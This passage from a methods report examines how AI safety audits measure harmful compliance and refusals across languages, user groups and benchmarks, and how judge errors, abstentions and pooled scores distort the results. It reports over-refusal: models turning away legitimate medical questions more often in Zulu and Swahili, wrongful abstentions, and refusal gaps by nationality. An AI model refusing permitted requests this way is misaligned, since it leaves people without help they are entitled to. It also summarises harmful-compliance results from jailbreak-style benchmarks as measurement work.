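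Some prompts were mistranslated. The highest values of τ belong to a request for help hot-wiring a car, which became a question about warming up a car in Bengali. Another Bengali translation changed "drugs" to "medicine", which turned a question about selling drugs to children into one about pharmaceuticals. Native speakers found noticeable faults in 11% of the 945 Chinese, Thai and Bengali translations they rated, but translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ overall. The speakers also reviewed 30 perfect translations with extreme values of τ and thought that 12 involved ideas or phrasing that did not carry over, such as American social security numbers.

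### English as the least safe language

Earlier studies found that models are less safe in low-resource languages, which have little training data. Deng and colleagues built MultiJail to study this problem. Zhang and colleagues ran the MultiJail prompts on newer models and found that English had the highest harmful compliance rate overall and was the least safe language for 22 of the 61 configurations. OpenAI's GPT models fit the older pattern and often did worst in Swahili or Javanese.

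The reversal was strongest in xAI's Grok models, which gave unsafe answers to 22.0% of English prompts, 15.4% of Javanese, 14.7% of Swahili and 12.3% of Bengali. These averages combine models that answer without step-by-step reasoning, whose rates were 35.4% in English and 18.8% in Bengali, with models that reason first, whose rates were 10.0% and 6.8%.

A model that does not understand a request may look safe because it fails to help. To test this, the team had GPT-4.1 mini check Grok's answers for signs of incomprehension, such as a request for a translation or a reply unrelated to the prompt. It found such signs in about 4% of the Javanese answers and a smaller share of those in the other languages. Excluding these answers raised the harmful compliance rate in Javanese from 15.4% to 16.1%, and the English rate remained 6 to 10 percentage points higher than the rates in the three low-resource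 languages. Excluding them would have closed the gap between English and Javanese only if they had made up about 31% of the Javanese answers.

The check catches only obvious confusion. GPT-4.1 mini was told to treat any refusal of a harmful request as genuine, so a model that recognised a few alarming words and refused without understanding the rest would pass as safe. Zhang and colleagues also read 300 prompts and answers from configurations that did worst in English, and found detailed help in English but short refusals in the other language. Their reading confirmed that behaviour differed between the languages but did not show why.

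Translation errors are an unlikely explanation. Answers were slightly less safe when the translation was worse, and mistakes such as translating "drugs" as "medicine" make a request sound more innocent, so these errors would make the other languages look less safe than they are.

In low-resource languages, the average rate may also understate how likely a user is to get an unsafe answer by repeating a prompt. A given English prompt tended to produce the same result each time, while more prompts in Swahili, Javanese and Bengali produced a mix of safe and unsafe answers.

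### How the choice of models shapes the result

The pooled result depends on how many configurations of each company's models the team included. Google supplied 24 of the 61, xAI 16, OpenAI 12, Anthropic 5 and DeepSeek 4. Grok was 6.7 points less safe in English than in Javanese, which alone adds 1.7 points to the pooled gap. English would still look less safe than Javanese overall even if the other 45 configurations were, on average, up to 2.4 points less safe in Javanese.

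The share of models that do worst in English depends even more on the counting method. The 22 configurations are all 16 from xAI, all 4 from DeepSeek and 2 of the 5 from Anthropic.

| What counts as one case | Share with English least safe |
|---|---|
| Configurations | 22 of 61 (36%) |
| Models | 6 of 16 (38%) |
| Configurations, without Grok | 6 of 45 (13%) |
| Companies, averaging their shares | 48% |

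If the ten languages did not differ at all, English would come last about 10% of the time. Excluding Grok, the MultiJail result is close to that. DeepSeek's failure rate was only about 3%, equivalent to about nine of the 315 prompts always failing, so a few prompts could decide which language comes last.

The four configurations of a model do not count as four separate findings, because they differ only in randomness. Their estimated safety (θ) differed by 0.044 on average, compared with 0.465 for different models with nearly equal harmful compliance rates. The correlation within a model was 0.997. For questions about how models differ, the 61 configurations carry about as much information as 16 independent models. Even 16 overstates the number of independent models, since the Google models include two pairs made up of a release and its preview version. Zhang and colleagues repeated their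 analysis with one configuration per model and got nearly the same share with English last, so the extra configurations did not distort the share. But a share of 6 in 16 has a 95% interval from about 18% to 61%, even if the models were a random sample.

On a second benchmark, 3,080 prompts from XSafety in four of the same languages and six new ones, English was again the least safe language for 22 configurations, this time out of 53. These included eight fewer Grok configurations than on MultiJail, and eight GPT configurations that had not been least safe in English on that benchmark. The repeated result supports the view that English can be the least safe language, but the change in which models were affected weakens the idea that this is a fixed trait of particular companies' models. Reporting only the two totals would hide this change.

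Pooling the languages also affects how the configurations rank. When Zhang and colleagues ranked them by θ instead of by the pooled harmful compliance rate, 43% moved by at least ten places. Within each language, rankings by the observed rate agreed closely with rankings by the statistical model's estimate for that language.

### Where low-resource languages are still less safe

Other recent work still finds that models refuse harmful prompts less often in low-resource languages. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, gave harmful and harmless prompts in 23 languages to three open models with 7 to 9 billion weights. The average refusal rate for harmful prompts was 87.9% in high-resource languages, 78.9% in a middle group and 43.9% in low-resource ones. Between the high-resource and low-resource groups, the rate fell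 from 85.6% to 28.8% for Qwen 2.5, from 83.5% to 32.5% for Llama 3.1, and from 94.5% to 70.3% for Google's Gemma 2.

These figures and Zhang's can both be right, because Aziz and colleagues tested small open models and Zhang and colleagues tested commercial ones. Aziz and colleagues class six languages as low-resource, including Amharic, Burmese and Yoruba, but only Swahili is also in MultiJail. The studies also used different measures. Aziz and colleagues counted refusals, and an answer in Khmer that is not a refusal may be too poor to help anyone do harm. Low-resource languages are therefore less safe in some models but not in others, and neither study shows which group an untested model belongs to.

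### Medical answers in nine languages

Refusals can also deprive people of legitimate help. *HealMed* (2026) consists of 1,000 medical questions and tasks in nine languages, with translations corrected by physicians and other medical experts. On its open-ended questions, GPT-4o explicitly refused 16 of 3,600 times (0.44%). Eight of those refusals were in Zulu and six in Swahili, out of 400 answers each, and none were in English. These are too few to show whether GPT-4o refuses more often in Zulu than in Swahili, but it clearly refuses more often in these two languages than in the other seven. The newer GPT-5.4 refused twice, once in Portuguese and once in Japanese, so not every OpenAI model has this gap.

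The refusal rate misses most of the problem in these languages because it doesn't measure the quality of the answers. A judge model scored answers from ten models and gave an overall score below 3 out of 5 to 10.3% of those in English, 47.2% in Swahili and 59.7% in Zulu. It gave 22.5% of the Zulu answers a low score for safety. Checking only for refusals would show that almost all Zulu speakers get an answer, but not how often that answer is bad.

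*HealMed* shows how an average across languages can hide gaps between them. On the multiple-choice and classification tasks, Qwen 2.5 72B had an overall accuracy of 65.0% and Gemma 3 27B had 65.3%. But Qwen was 26.8 points less accurate in the lower-resource languages than in the others, while Gemma was only 9.7 points less accurate. The average for lower-resource languages also hides differences among them. Across 14 models, accuracy was 5.9 points lower in Thai than in English, about the same drop as in Japanese, but 15.4 points lower in Swahili and 28.9 points lower in Zulu.

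*HealMed* also kept its original machine translations, which helps show how much translation can distort such comparisons. Correcting them changed accuracy by an average of 5.8 points in Zulu, 4.9 in Thai and 3.8 in Swahili, sometimes up and sometimes down. Translation alone could therefore account for a 5-point gap between languages on an uncorrected benchmark, but Zulu's 28.9-point gap is too large to explain this way.

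### Election questions in English and Spanish

A gap between languages can also depend on the task. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026), a report for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, an organisation that studies extremism and disinformation, tested six chatbot models on questions about voting in ten US states ahead of the 2026 midterm elections. Each state had 15 ordinary voters' questions, such as whether one can vote by mail, and five leading questions built on false or misleading claims. The models answered every question in both English and Spanish.

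On the ordinary questions, 71% of the English answers were accurate and complete, compared with 55% of the Spanish ones. Most of the difference came from omissions, such as a missing deadline, but outdated or wrong answers were also more common in Spanish (18%, compared with 12% in English). On the leading questions, the models rejected the false claim in 91% of English answers and 89% of Spanish ones. An evaluator who used only the leading questions would have found the models about equally good in both languages, and one who averaged all 20 questions per state would have reported a moderate gap that matches neither type of question.

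The gap between English and Spanish on ordinary questions also differed between models. In English, xAI's Grok 4.3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored almost the same, at 66% and 64%. In Spanish, Grok scored about 56% and DeepSeek 40%. GPT-5.5 fell from 89% to 82%, which could be chance, since each model answered 150 questions per language, once each. GPT-5.5 had the best overall result, but it was accurate and complete on only 70% of questions about Arizona. All the models except Gemini 3.5 Flash gave an outdated deadline for Arizona voters to fix a problem with their signature.

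de la Fuente and colleagues chose states with recent legal changes or disputes, so the error rates are probably higher than they would be nationwide. They also reached five of the six models through developers' interfaces, which may lack the safeguards of the consumer apps. Neither choice obviously favours English over Spanish, so the language gap is more likely to carry over to ordinary use than the rates themselves.

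A good answer to a false claim rejects it and sends the voter to a reliable source. Although the English and Spanish answers handled false claims almost equally well, 81% of the English answers sent the voter to a reliable source, compared with 69% of the Spanish ones.

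## How unscored answers and judge errors distort subgroup rates

An audit can report the wrong subgroup rates if some answers never receive a score, or if the judge makes more mistakes in one subgroup than in another. This can happen even when every model gets the same prompts and the results are separated by language or group.

### A reversal on a shared test

Even when two models take the same test, a reversal can occur if each model is scored only on the questions it answered. Suppose a test has 50 easy and 50 hard questions. Model A answers all of them, while model B answers 40 of the easy ones and 10 of the hard ones.

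| Correct answers | Easy | Hard | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, out of those answered | 45 of 50 (90%) | 20 of 50 (40%) | 65 of 100 (65%) |
| B, out of those answered | 34 of 40 (85%) | 3 of 10 (30%) | 37 of 50 (74%) |
| B, out of all questions | 34 of 50 (68%) | 3 of 50 (6%) | 37 of 100 (37%) |

A is more accurate than B on both easy and hard questions, yet A scores 65% and B scores 74%. Both models got the same test, but B skipped hard questions, so easy questions make up 80% of its answers and 50% of A's. Whether a model answers is therefore a collider, like refusal in the earlier example of open and disguised requests.

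Dividing by all 100 questions removes the reversal, but whether that is fair depends on the purpose of the test. If the evaluator wants to measure what B knows, the skipped questions are missing data, because B might have got some of them right. On the easy questions, B would have scored 68% if it had got all ten skipped ones wrong and 88% if it had got them all right, both below A's 90%. On the hard questions, B could have scored anywhere from 6% to 86%, so the test cannot show which model knows more of the hard material.

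For an evaluator who cares about usefulness, a skipped question is a separate outcome, because a wrong answer can do more harm than no answer. Suppose a correct answer scores 1, a skipped question 0 and a wrong answer −λ. A then scores 65 − 35λ and B scores 37 − 13λ, so B scores higher when λ is above about 1.27. B is therefore the better choice for anyone who thinks a wrong answer does more than about 1.27 times as much harm as a correct answer does good.

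### How factuality benchmarks treat abstentions

Google's FACTS benchmark results include the figures needed to spot this problem. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) reports accuracy with both denominators for models that had to answer 2,104 factual questions from memory.

| Model | Correct, out of all questions | Correct, out of those attempted | Not attempted |
|---|---|---|---|
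| o3 | 57.0% | 58.2% | 1.9% |
| GPT-5 | 55.7% | 64.3% | 13.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 43.2% | 48.7% | 11.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 16.0% | 49.6% | 67.6% |

The order of o3 and GPT-5 depends on whether the denominator includes skipped questions, and so does the order of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini. GPT-5 would have matched o3's 57.0% if it had gotten about 10% of its skipped questions right, which seems easily achievable. GPT-5 mini would have needed about 40% to match GPT-5.1, which is less likely because it got only half right even among the questions it chose to answer.

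The FACTS ranking is based on the share of all questions a model answers correctly. This prevents a model from raising its score by skipping hard questions. But "I don't know" scores the same as a wrong answer, so guessing can raise a model's score and never lower it. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this and publish the other figures as secondary measures.

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating et al., 2025) instead subtracts a point for each wrong answer. Its index is 100 × (correct − incorrect) / all questions, which corresponds to λ = 1. On 6,000 questions, Claude 4.1 Opus came first with 4.8, although it answered 36% correctly and Grok 4 and GPT-5 each answered 39% correctly. A model that skipped every question would have scored 0 and ranked fourth of 36, so a high rank on this index does not always mean a model is useful. The leader also varied by subject, with Claude 4.1 Opus first in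 law, software engineering and the humanities, GPT-5.1 in business, and Grok 4 in health and science.

In *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, Ravikumar (2026) proposes publishing the ranking for a range of penalties because no single penalty suits every use. He rescored eight older models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. When the penalty (λ) rose from 1 to 2, OpenAI's o1-preview fell from first to fifth, and Claude 3 Sonnet, which had skipped 75% of the questions, rose from fourth to first. A model that skipped every question would have scored higher than all eight at both penalties.

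Ravikumar also recommends matching questions for difficulty and reporting abstention by subgroup alongside accuracy on attempted questions. A model that skips more medical questions in Swahili may be right to do so if it knows less in Swahili. If it skips more equally difficult questions in Swahili than in other languages, Swahili speakers lose help that the model could have given. Accuracy on attempted questions is only indirect evidence of this loss, because it covers only the questions the model answered. An evaluator can get more direct evidence by telling the model to answer the skipped questions and scoring those answers separately.

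Abstention rates also depend on the answer format. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) removed the correct answers to some reading questions and measured how often models picked a wrong answer instead of abstaining. The rate ranged from 17% to 100% across models, and from 10% to 56% when the answer choices included a "none" option. With that option, however, ten of the eleven models also abstained more often on questions that did have a correct answer. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) counts these wrongful abstentions separately from appropriate ones, because an overcautious model and a well-judged one can have the same overall abstention rate.

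### Bias scores that miss refusals

Researchers testing for bias often discard refusals before scoring, because a reply such as "I can't assist with that request" contains little to score. *Refusal Is Not Scored* (Kashif, Sadek and colleagues, 2026) examined what this step removes. The study used 60 prompts about people with a current or past mental health condition, half of them American and half North Korean. The prompts asked how the model would feel about, for example, renting a room to the person or working with them. Three small open models answered each prompt in two versions, giving 360 answers. Another 360 answers concerned practical decisions, such as whether to help someone with housing.

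All the refusals came from one model, Llama 3.1 8B. On the questions about feelings, it refused 43 of 60 times when the person was North Korean and 20 of 60 times when the person was American. On the practical questions, it refused 58 times for the North Korean and 33 times for the American. An audit that discarded refusals would have missed both gaps.

Kashif and colleagues then put the refusals back and scored everything with seven common tools: two word lists, a toxicity classifier and four judge models. None detected the gap in refusals, and several made the treatment of North Koreans look better than before. On the questions about feelings, for instance, the Llama judge had flagged answers about North Koreans as biased 2.38 times as often as answers about Americans, and including refusals lowered that ratio to 2.03.

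Most of this fall comes from counting refusals in the denominator. Each nationality had 180 answers, and removing the refusals left 137 for North Koreans and 160 for Americans. When the refusals are included, a tool that never flags them finds the same number of biased answers in each group but divides both numbers by 180. The ratio between the groups therefore falls by 14% (to 137/160 of its old value), however well the tool judges the other answers. The researchers point out that each tool evaluates one answer at a time, but a gap in refusals is visible only by comparing the groups.

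One word list, HurtLex, did show a larger disparity with refusals included, but only because it contains the word "can", which the software had extracted from "can't". Without that entry, the increase disappeared. The original refusal filter recognised "can't" only with a straight apostrophe, but Llama had used a curly one in 20 of its refusals about North Koreans. If the team had not noticed, it would have reported that Llama refused practical questions about North Koreans 1.15 times as often as those about Americans, when the true figure was 1.76.

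The study shows that content-based scores can miss a large gap in refusals, but not how common such gaps are. Only one model, which was small and compressed, refused at all, and its refusals may have been triggered by sanctions on North Korea rather than by nationality itself.

Kashif and colleagues recommend publishing each group's refusal rate next to the rate of bias among the answers. They also recommend counting replies that open with a disclaimer about being an AI and then answer. These replies were more common for Americans (28 of 160) than for North Koreans (8 of 137). Even alongside the refusal rate, the bias rate can be unreliable when a model answers few questions. Llama answered only 2 of the 60 practical questions about North Koreans, and those two answers are almost no evidence of what it would have written for the other 58.

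### What counts as a refusal

Even when an audit counts refusals, its results depend on how it defines them. *Dialect vs Demographics* tested Google's Gemma 3 12B on 2,201 unfinished sentences from the BOLD dataset, each in six versions, and required one-sentence replies. In three versions, the user stated an identity, such as "I'm Black Male and a Sales Executive". In the other three, the user gave no identity and wrote the instruction in African American English, Singaporean English or standard English.

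A filter for set phrases flagged 1,743 of the 13,206 replies. Only 38 of these were hard refusals, or statements that the model could not answer. The other 1,705 were soft refusals, such as requests for the full prompt.

| Stated identity | Hard refusals | Soft refusals | All refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 7 | 630 | 637 (28.9%) |
| White | 15 | 440 | 455 (20.7%) |
| Singaporean | 6 | 408 | 414 (18.8%) |
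| None, standard English | 5 | 95 | 100 (4.5%) |

The model refused White users most often if only hard refusals are counted, but Black users most often, by a wide margin, if both kinds are. The difference between 15 and 7 hard refusals could easily be chance, unlike the difference between 637 and 455.

The researchers count soft refusals because the user gets no answer either way. That is a good reason to report them, but it doesn't show that they are safety refusals. The prompts were unfinished sentences, so Gemma may have misunderstood the task when it asked for the rest. The researchers reply that Gemma often completed a sentence for one user and not for another. This is good evidence that the stated identity affected the reply, but identity could also have affected whether Gemma was confused. Most of the increase came from stating any identity, which raised the rate from 4.5% to 20.7%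 for White users. Stating a Black identity rather than a White one added another 8 points.

Two people checked the filter on 504 replies and found no false alarms and two or three missed refusals, so the paper reports that the filter catches 98.5% of refusals. But refusals made up a far larger share of the sample than of the full data. When refusals are rarer, even a low rate of missed refusals among unflagged replies can be a large share of all refusals. If the missed refusals all came from Gemma, the filter caught only about 91% of Gemma's refusals in the full data. The sample was also balanced by model and topic but not by user identity, so it cannot show whether the filter missed more refusals for some users than for others.

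Some answers cannot be scored because the request failed or the reply was ambiguous. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan, 2025) advises leaving these out of the rates and reporting them separately. If a report gives the number of unscored answers for each subgroup, readers can work out the range in which each rate could fall. Suppose a judge finds 20 unsafe answers among 1,000 in English and the same number among 1,000 in Zulu, but cannot label another 20 of the English answers and 150 of the Zulu ones. Leaving out the unlabeled answers gives similar rates of 2.0% and 2.4%, but the true rate could be from 2% to 4% in English and from 2% to 17% in Zulu.

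### When the judge errs more in one language

A judge can also distort the rates by mislabelling answers. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the standard formula. If θ is the true rate of unsafe answers, s is the share of unsafe answers that the judge catches, and f is the share of safe answers that it wrongly flags, then

measured rate = θs + (1 − θ)f.

Suppose that 2% of a model's answers are unsafe in each of two languages and that the judge catches 90% of them in both. It wrongly flags 1% of safe answers in one language and 6% in the other. The measured rates are then

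- 0.02 × 90% + 0.98 × 1% = 2.8%
- 0.02 × 90% + 0.98 × 6% = 7.7%

The model seems almost three times as unsafe in the second language, although it is equally safe in both. More than three quarters of the answers the judge flags in that language are safe.

When unsafe answers are rare, false alarms distort the measured rate more than missed failures do, because the judge has many more safe answers to misclassify. If the judge had a false alarm rate of 1% in both languages but caught only 60% of unsafe answers in the second, the measured unsafe rates would be 2.8% and 2.2%.

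Judges seem to perform differently across languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), a joint test in ten languages, found that a judge model's labels differed from human labels by more than 5% in six of them. Attempts to get around the model's safeguards produced the most disagreements in every language where they were tested, except English. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) describes a judge that labelled an English answer safe and its Hindi translation unsafe for lacking warnings, although the English answer had no warnings either. Zhang and colleagues' finding that English was often the least safe language therefore depends partly on whether GPT-5.2 judged all ten languages equally well.

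The evidence is weaker for differences between groups of people. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) compared a model's labels with those of human raters from different demographic groups in three datasets. After correction for multiple comparisons, none of its 21 tests showed a significant difference in error rates. But in one dataset, the model disagreed with Black raters 38% of the time and with other ethnic groups 23% to 30% of the time. A gap that large would matter if it were real, so the lack of significance offers little reassurance.

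### Why changing the judge may not change a comparison

If the judge makes errors at the same rates in two subgroups, the false alarms cancel when one measured rate is subtracted from the other:

measured difference = (s − f) × true difference.

If a judge has the same error rates in two subgroups, its errors shrink the difference between their measured rates but cannot reverse it, unless the judge flags safe answers more often than unsafe ones. The errors distort the ratio more. With true unsafe-answer rates of 2% and 4%, a judge that catches 90% of unsafe answers and wrongly flags 6% of safe ones gives measured rates of 7.7% and 9.4%. The difference falls from 2 points to 1.7, while the ratio falls from 2 to 1.2.

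This probably explains why the change of judge in the pilot for *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal*, which took Gemini's measured unsafe rate from 6.4% to 17.4%, had much less effect on a comparison between prompts whose harmful part was in Chinese and prompts whose harmful part was in English. Translating that part raised the unsafe rate by 11.5 points according to one judge and 9.9 points according to the other. (These differences count a prompt as unsafe if either of two answers was, so they are not directly comparable with the overall rates.)

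The two judges mostly differed in strictness. The stricter one agreed with 147 of the more lenient one's 152 unsafe labels and added 266 of its own. If each judge were about equally strict with both kinds of prompt, switching judges would change the overall unsafe rate much more than the comparison between the two kinds.

In the main experiment, the researchers checked both judges against human labels on 185 answers. The judges agreed with the humans on whether an answer was a refusal in 182 and 183 cases, and on whether it was unsafe in 178 and 177. Nearly all of their errors about safety were safe answers marked as unsafe. The sample had only five or six answers for each of the 36 combinations of model and language arrangement, far too few to show whether the errors were more common in some languages than in others.

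### Checking the judge in each subgroup

An evaluator who knows the judge's error rates can solve the formula for the true rate:

θ = (measured rate − f) / (s − f).

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends using it with error rates estimated from a sample of answers that humans have also labelled. In the two-language example, it brings both 2.8% and 7.7% back to 2%.

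The correction works only if the evaluator estimates the error rates separately for each language. A human check that gave the two languages equal weight would find an average false alarm rate of 3.5%. Using that figure for both languages would change the measured rates to −0.8% and 4.8%. A negative rate is impossible, and the false gap between the languages would grow from 4.9 to 5.7 points.

A judge's error rates may not carry over from one model to another either. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) explains that reusing them for a new model assumes the judge makes the same errors on that model's answers. According to the paper, the correction also becomes unstable when a judge flags unsafe answers barely more often than safe ones, because s − f is then close to zero.

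The main obstacle to correcting the rate is the number of human labels needed. If humans label 200 answers in the second language as safe and the judge flagged 12 of them (6%), the corrected rate has a margin of error of nearly 4 points, about twice the true rate. Reducing the margin to 1 point would take about 3,000 answers labeled safe.

When unsafe answers are rare, humans can label fewer answers by reviewing every answer the judge flags, plus a random sample of the rest. Out of 1,000 answers in the second language, the judge would flag about 77, and the reviewers would find that 18 of them were unsafe. If they found no unsafe answers in a random 300 of the other 923, the judge would probably have missed no more than about nine. The unsafe rate would then probably be between 1.8% and 2.7%, and the reviewers would have labeled 377 answers instead of thousands.

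Errors in assigning cases to subgroups cause a similar problem. Some researchers use language models to guess people's ethnicity from their names. *Who Gets Counted?* (2026) explains that mistaken guesses mix the groups and usually make them look more alike. If two groups of equal size have failure rates of 2% and 10%, and a model assigns 80% of each group correctly, the measured rates will be 3.6% and 8.4%, and the gap will shrink from 8 points to 4.8. With more than two groups, or if the model declines to classify some names, the gap can grow instead. The remedy is again to have humans check a sample from each group, including the names the model declined to classify.

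## Whether a single safety score can be justified

Reporting separate rates for every language, topic, user group and answer format can produce hundreds of numbers for each model. A customer has to choose one model, and a developer or regulator has to decide whether a model is safe enough to release. A single score makes both decisions easier and also has statistical advantages.

### The case for one number

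Ranking models requires a single scale. If one model refuses more harmful requests and another answers more harmless ones, neither ranks higher until someone decides how much each kind of failure matters. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, ranks leading models on a public dashboard, described in its *AI Safety Newsletter #66*. The dashboard's Risk Index combines six tests of high-risk behaviour. Every model takes the same tests, which rules out a Simpson reversal. A scoring rule published in advance also prevents developers from advertising whichever subgroup makes their model look best.

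Averages are also less noisy than subgroup rates. Suppose one model fails on 4% of prompts in each of ten languages, another fails on 7%, and the evaluator has 100 prompts per language. Within one language, the 95% margin of error on the 3-point gap is about 6 points, so the evaluator could easily miss the difference. Across all 1,000 prompts, the margin is about 2 points.

A composite may also measure something real. If one underlying trait, such as a general tendency to refuse dangerous requests, drives most of a model's behaviour, then each test measures that trait with some error, and averaging cancels much of the error. In the simplest item response model, which Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models* calls by its usual name, the Rasch model, the total score even captures everything the answers reveal about the trait. Let xⱼ be 1 if the answer to item j is safe and 0 if it is not. The probability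 of a model's full set of answers is

exp(θ Σxⱼ − Σxⱼbⱼ) / Π[1 + exp(θ − bⱼ)],

where θ is again the model's ability and bⱼ the item's difficulty. The only feature of the answers that appears alongside θ is Σxⱼ, the number of safe ones. Two models that each answer 80 of the same 100 prompts safely therefore get the same estimated ability, whichever 20 they failed.

A single trait would also let developers test models with fewer questions. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) chose questions one at a time based on each model's earlier answers. About ten questions were enough to rank models on HarmBench almost as the full benchmark did, with a rank correlation of at least 0.92. A developer could run such a test after every small update.

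### How to test for a common trait

Factor analysis looks for common traits in the correlations between tests. As *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) explains, the analyst treats models as test-takers and separates the variation that tests share from the variation specific to each test.

Suppose that models take four tests and that their scores on any two have a correlation of 0.6. The eigenvalues of the correlation matrix, which show how much of the variation each successive combination of tests captures, are 2.8, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4. The first combination captures 70% of the total, seven times as much as the second, so one number describes the models fairly well. If the tests instead formed two pairs, with a correlation of 0.6 within each pair and none between them, the eigenvalues would be 1.6, 1.6, 0.4 and 0.4. The first combination would capture no more than the second, and a single number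 would lose half of what the tests share.

A high ratio does not guarantee that the average is useful, because a strong negative correlation also produces a high ratio. Suppose that scores for refusing harmful requests and scores for answering harmless ones have a correlation of −0.8 across models. The eigenvalues are 1.8 and 0.2, so one trait accounts for 90% of the variation, but models that do well on one test tend to do badly on the other. If the analyst standardizes both scores and averages them, the trait cancels out and the average has only a tenth of the variance of either score.

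Generalizability analysis estimates how well an average over some tests would predict an average over other tests of the same kind. This matters because people report scores in the expectation that they hold beyond the particular test items, as Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity* points out. Let V be the variance of models' true overall levels and W the variance of their particular strengths and weaknesses on individual tests. With n tests, and ignoring other sources of error, the reliability of the average is

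G = V / (V + W/n).

If W is three times V, four tests give a reliability of 0.57 and twelve give 0.80. If V is zero, the reliability is zero no matter how many tests there are.

### One trait across kinds of harmful request

Zhang and colleagues ran a factor analysis on how their 61 configurations answered MultiJail, whose harmful prompts cover 18 categories. The first eigenvalue was 7.37 times the second, well above the ratio of 3 they required to treat safety as one trait. A configuration that was safer in one category was generally safer in the others. After they accounted for this trait, answers within a category were almost uncorrelated (0.027 on average, where 0.2 is the usual warning level).

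On XSafety, the ratio was only 3.31, which the team calls borderline. XSafety may measure more than one trait, but noise could also explain the lower ratio, because the team ran XSafety once and MultiJail ten times. In their simulation of models with a single trait, the first component captured 24% of the variation with one answer per prompt and 73% with ten.

The MultiJail result is also less certain than it looks, because its 61 configurations come from only 16 models. Failure rates reached 28.1% for xAI's Grok models but no more than 11.8% for any other company's. A single company whose models do worse in every category is enough to make all the categories correlate, even if the other companies' models differ in more complicated ways. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) notes that factor analysis assumes the same structure for every test-taker and that researchers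 have largely neglected this assumption for language models.

Other evidence supports total scores within a benchmark. Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, fitted a single trait to each of six safety benchmarks. The resulting rankings had a correlation of at least 0.97 with rankings by the share of safe answers, so that share is a good substitute for the trait estimate. The correlation is weaker evidence that a single trait exists, because the estimate is a weighted count of the same safe answers. The team did not extend the argument across benchmarks, reasoning that the benchmarks target different kinds of harm.

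### Several traits across safety properties

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues collected answers from 192 models to eight benchmarks, estimated each model's ability on each benchmark, and ran a factor analysis on the 134 models with complete scores. One factor explained 47% of the variation, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. By comparison, a single factor explained 75% of the variation in 156 models' scores on ten capability benchmarks in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026).

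| Factor | Benchmarks | How answers are scored |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, AHB, OR-Bench-Hard (reversed) | By a language model |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA, Do-Not-Answer | By a text-similarity model or a classifier |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench, Health-ORSC | By matching set phrases |

Refusal strictness was almost uncorrelated with truthfulness (0.01) and moderately correlated with contextual harm (0.65). The number of factors is uncertain, since some statistical criteria favoured two. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues regard only the existence of at least two factors as robust.

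The names of the factors are even less certain. AdvBench and Do-Not-Answer test whether models refuse harmful requests, as HarmBench does, but neither is in the same group as HarmBench. The three groups match the three ways of scoring answers, so differences in scoring may partly explain the grouping. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect among benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal. Benchmarks that shared a question and scoring format ranked models more similarly than benchmarks that shared a subject.

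Models that did better on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench did worse on OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests, with correlations between −0.67 and −0.77. The scoring method cannot explain this conflict between refusal and over-refusal, because language models scored the answers to both. Averaging the three scores cancels much of the trait they share. The best 25 questions for each model reproduced the ranking by this average with a correlation of only 0.79. Reversing the OR-Bench-Hard score, so that refusing always counted in a model's favour, raised the correlation to 0.96. The reversed composite is easier to measure but a poor measure of safety, because a model that refused everything would come first.

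Ai2's *BenchMIRT* (2026) provides a second test of the idea that safety benchmarks share one trait. Ai2, a nonprofit research institute, used the answers of 100 open-weight models to more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks, six of reasoning and ten of safety. Its statistical model allowed each question to depend on several traits and did not use the benchmarks' labels. Two main traits emerged, which Ai2 identifies as general reasoning and safety. The table shows how strongly scores on five of the safety benchmarks correlate with each trait. (Ai2's safety scale runs from safer to less safe, so the signs in the last column are reversed here.)

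| Benchmark | General reasoning | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 0.32 | 0.90 |
| XSTest | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| ToxiGen | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| BBQ | 0.85 | 0.06 |
| WMDP | −0.89 | −0.21 |

BBQ scores rise with reasoning ability and are almost unrelated to the safety trait, so a low score may mean that a model misread the passage. WMDP tests for knowledge that could help someone build a weapon or attack a computer, and weaker models look safer on it because they know less. An average that includes both benchmarks therefore rewards a more capable model on BBQ and penalises it on WMDP.

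Desai and colleagues reached the same conclusion about BBQ using 53 models. BBQ accuracy ranked the models more as reasoning benchmarks did than as other bias tests did. They also found that safety benchmarks labelled with the same concept often agreed only weakly, and that refusal and over-refusal were negatively correlated. Their main findings held for models released before October 2024 and for later ones, whereas all of Ai2's models date from March 2025 or earlier.

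Ai2 found that the plain average was slightly better than the two-trait statistical model at ranking AI models by their performance on unseen questions from the same benchmarks. The two-trait model was better at predicting individual answers, getting 79% right compared with 70% for predictions based on each AI model's average.

### A composite with an estimated reliability of zero

Gringras ran a generalizability analysis on the experiment with six models, four set-ups and four benchmarks. The estimated reliability of a composite safety score was 0.000, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.752. Differences between models that changed from one benchmark to another made up 71.4% of the variation. Gemini, for example, came second on BBQ and last on sycophancy.

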